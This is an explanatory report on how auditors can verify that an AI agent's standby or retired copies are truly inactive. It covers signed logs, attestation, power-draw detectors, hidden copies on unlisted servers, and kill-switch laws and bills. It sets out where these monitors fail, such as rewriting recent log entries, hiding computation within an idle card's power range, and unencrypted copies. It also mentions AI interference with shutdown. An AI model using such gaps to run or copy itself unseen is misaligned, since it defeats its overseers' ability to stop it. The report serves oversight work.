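If the bank's auditor asks whether version 7 ran last month, an ordinary log is weak evidence because the company's administrators could have edited it. A signed log makes later editing detectable. Each entry contains a hash of the entry before it, the logging program signs each entry, and the company sends the latest hash to the auditor every hour. If somebody then removed an entry from last Tuesday, every later hash would change and no longer match the auditor's copies.

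The company could still rewrite entries made since the last hourly hash. More seriously, a signed log shows only what the logging program recorded. If the program never recorded that version 7 started, the signatures would all be valid and the log would look complete. The numbered test requests help with this too, because a log without them must be incomplete.

Attestation, the processor's signed statement of the software it has loaded, can also serve as evidence. The auditor sends a new random number for the processor to include in the statement, so the company cannot reuse an old statement. If the statement covers the logging program, the auditor has evidence that this machine was running the approved version of that program.

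Monfared and colleagues point out that current attestation tools do not show how a machine was used. They also note that researchers have broken NVIDIA's protected mode at low cost. NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks from its security claims, which matters when the company under audit owns the machine.

They propose giving the processor a timed task instead. One of their tests distinguishes data in the processor's own memory from data stored elsewhere, which takes longer to read. An auditor could adapt it by having the machine fill almost all its graphics memory with random data and return a hash within a time limit. If version 7's weights were taking up that memory, the hash should arrive late. A hash returned on time would show only that the weights were not loaded during the test, and the test would not suit a standby that is supposed to keep them loaded.

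The auditor also needs to know that the machine being checked today is the one the company named last month. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a program that measures how long different parts of a graphics processor take to reach different regions of its memory. A small certificate records the pattern of these times, so a customer renting a processor can check its identity, type and rough location without special access.

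### How accurately a meter can confirm that hardware is idle

Most research on this question concerns possible international agreements on AI, under which inspectors would check that data centres are not secretly training models. It therefore measures how well detectors can tell training from everything else. If an idle copy became active, the data centre would be running a model rather than training one, so the published accuracy figures apply only in part.

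Two studies tested ways to detect AI training, but their accuracy figures don't measure how well the methods recognise an idle processor. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98.2 percent accuracy in identifying training from processors' built-in counters, across 1,404 runs on nine types of processor. Only 34 of those runs were idle, and that figure applies only if nobody tampers with the counters. Gargiulo and Kulp used an external probe to sort five-second recordings into training, running a model, and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Idle was one of 25 activities in the non-AI group.

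Kimpson's detector follows a proposal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), in which an inspector records the power draw during approved activity and later looks for departures from it. With complete recordings, the detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of training windows. It wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of idle windows on the test day, which led to one alarm in 8.35 hours. It flagged 9 percent of windows in the following day's idle recording, so even an idle processor's power draw can change from one day to the next.

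To monitor an inactive copy, an inspector would approve only idling and expect the detector to raise an alarm whenever the model ran. Kimpson tested the reverse of this arrangement, but not the arrangement itself. A detector that had learned only from a model generating text was in alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time, so idling and generating text produce different currents. The experiment used one processor and a very small model, with 168 million parameters.

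A simple energy meter provides less information. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured an idle A100, an older NVIDIA processor. It drew as little as 62.9 watts when cold, at least 73.4 watts with data in its memory, and up to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. Allowing for meter error, the range for a card holding data was 31.3 watts wide. The cheapest realistic language-model work they measured cost 2.53 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The most work that could hide in that range is therefore:

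hidden operations per second = 31.3 watts / 2.53 picojoules ≈ 12.4 trillion

This is only 4 percent of the card's rated speed of 312 trillion. But a model with 10 billion parameters needs about 20 billion operations to read one text token, so at this speed it could read about 600 tokens a second. If an invoice arrives every three seconds, that is about 1,800 tokens per invoice. In the worst case, a standby could read every invoice the company receives while its energy use stayed within the range for an idle card. The highest idle readings lasted only moments, so a meter that records power over time should detect this activity better than one that records only total energy.

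### Copies on other machines

Signed logs, attestation and power meters cover only machines the auditor knows about. If an engineer copied version 7's files to an unlisted server, the records from the listed servers would not change.

Searching for unlisted machines from outside is not practical for a copy as small as Version 7, which might need only one server. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), even a site with 10,000 H100-class processors has no distinctive power signature from outside, and other large electricity users also draw the roughly 10 megawatts it needs. An operator could also generate its own electricity.

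The auditor can learn more from the services that a hidden copy would need. The key service's records show every machine that received version 7's encryption key, but they do not cover unencrypted copies. If only the payment service holds a bank key, the auditor can compare its records with the bank's. A payment that appears only in the bank's records did not go through the payment service. If there are no such payments, a hidden copy may still exist, but it has not bypassed the payment service to pay anyone.

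### What the law requires

Laws and bills on stopping AI usually refer to a system or model and do not mention its individual copies.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to let people oversee the systems during use, including by stopping them in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Paying supplier invoices is not a listed use, so the invoice company's agent would probably fall outside both articles.

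Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It would cover AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earns at least $500 million a year from them. The invoice company is too small to be covered, but the developer of its model might be.

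Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after certain incidents, including interference with a shutdown instruction. Fines for violating an order could reach $20 million a day. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, so a broken monitor would delay the report.

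The bill requires a company to preserve the model's weights and operating records after an order. Officials writing the detailed rules must also consider requiring companies to move services that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. A rollback copy could take over those services, but a standby of the same version would have the same fault.

Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill as under deliberation. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* reports that a Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button" to shut down AI systems.

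California tried to define shutdown more precisely in its bill SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping training, the model itself, and all derivatives under the developer's control, including unmodified copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

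| Law or bill | Status | Running standby | Stored copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, with duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably covered as part of the system in use | Not covered while out of use |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | The same | Covered if it belongs to the faulty system | The provider may have to stop its supply or use but can keep the files |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Under deliberation in the House | Covered, because the company must be able to stop the model from answering | Kept after an order, and an earlier version may take over |
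| Senate bill | Announced in September 2026 | Depends on how the bill defines shutdown | The same |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Covered if the developer controlled it | Included in the definition, but with no duty to delete it |

None of these definitions explicitly covers leftover work, such as version 8's 25 scheduled payments.

### The dispute over mandatory shutdown

Rep. Ted Lieu argues that AI systems must have kill switches and that the government needs clear authority to use them (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). Many AI companies have promised to share information with the government and let it test models before release, but they are not required to be able to switch those models off (Vísir, an Icelandic news site, *Vilja tryggja að hægt sé að óvirkja gervigreindina*). Supporters of the kill-switch bill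 include the campaign groups ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and The Alliance for Secure AI.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes the mandate. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law to stop an intrusion immediately. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety".

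Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal kill switch is nearly impossible today, and compared it to shutting down the internet. He advises companies to control the agents they run. His objection does not apply to the House bill, because the bill leaves each company to shut down its own models and gives the government no direct access to their servers, as Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains.

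Another objection is that shutting down a model could interrupt essential services that depend on it. The bill only partly addresses this, by requiring officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing a model down or disabling one capability.

Thierer's concern about a legal minimum is harder to answer. The bill requires officials to verify a shutdown only after an emergency order. Unless the detailed rules add earlier tests, a company could claim for years that it can shut down its models, and nobody would find a forgotten standby copy until an emergency. Regular drills with outside observers would reveal such a copy sooner but would add to the cost of complying.
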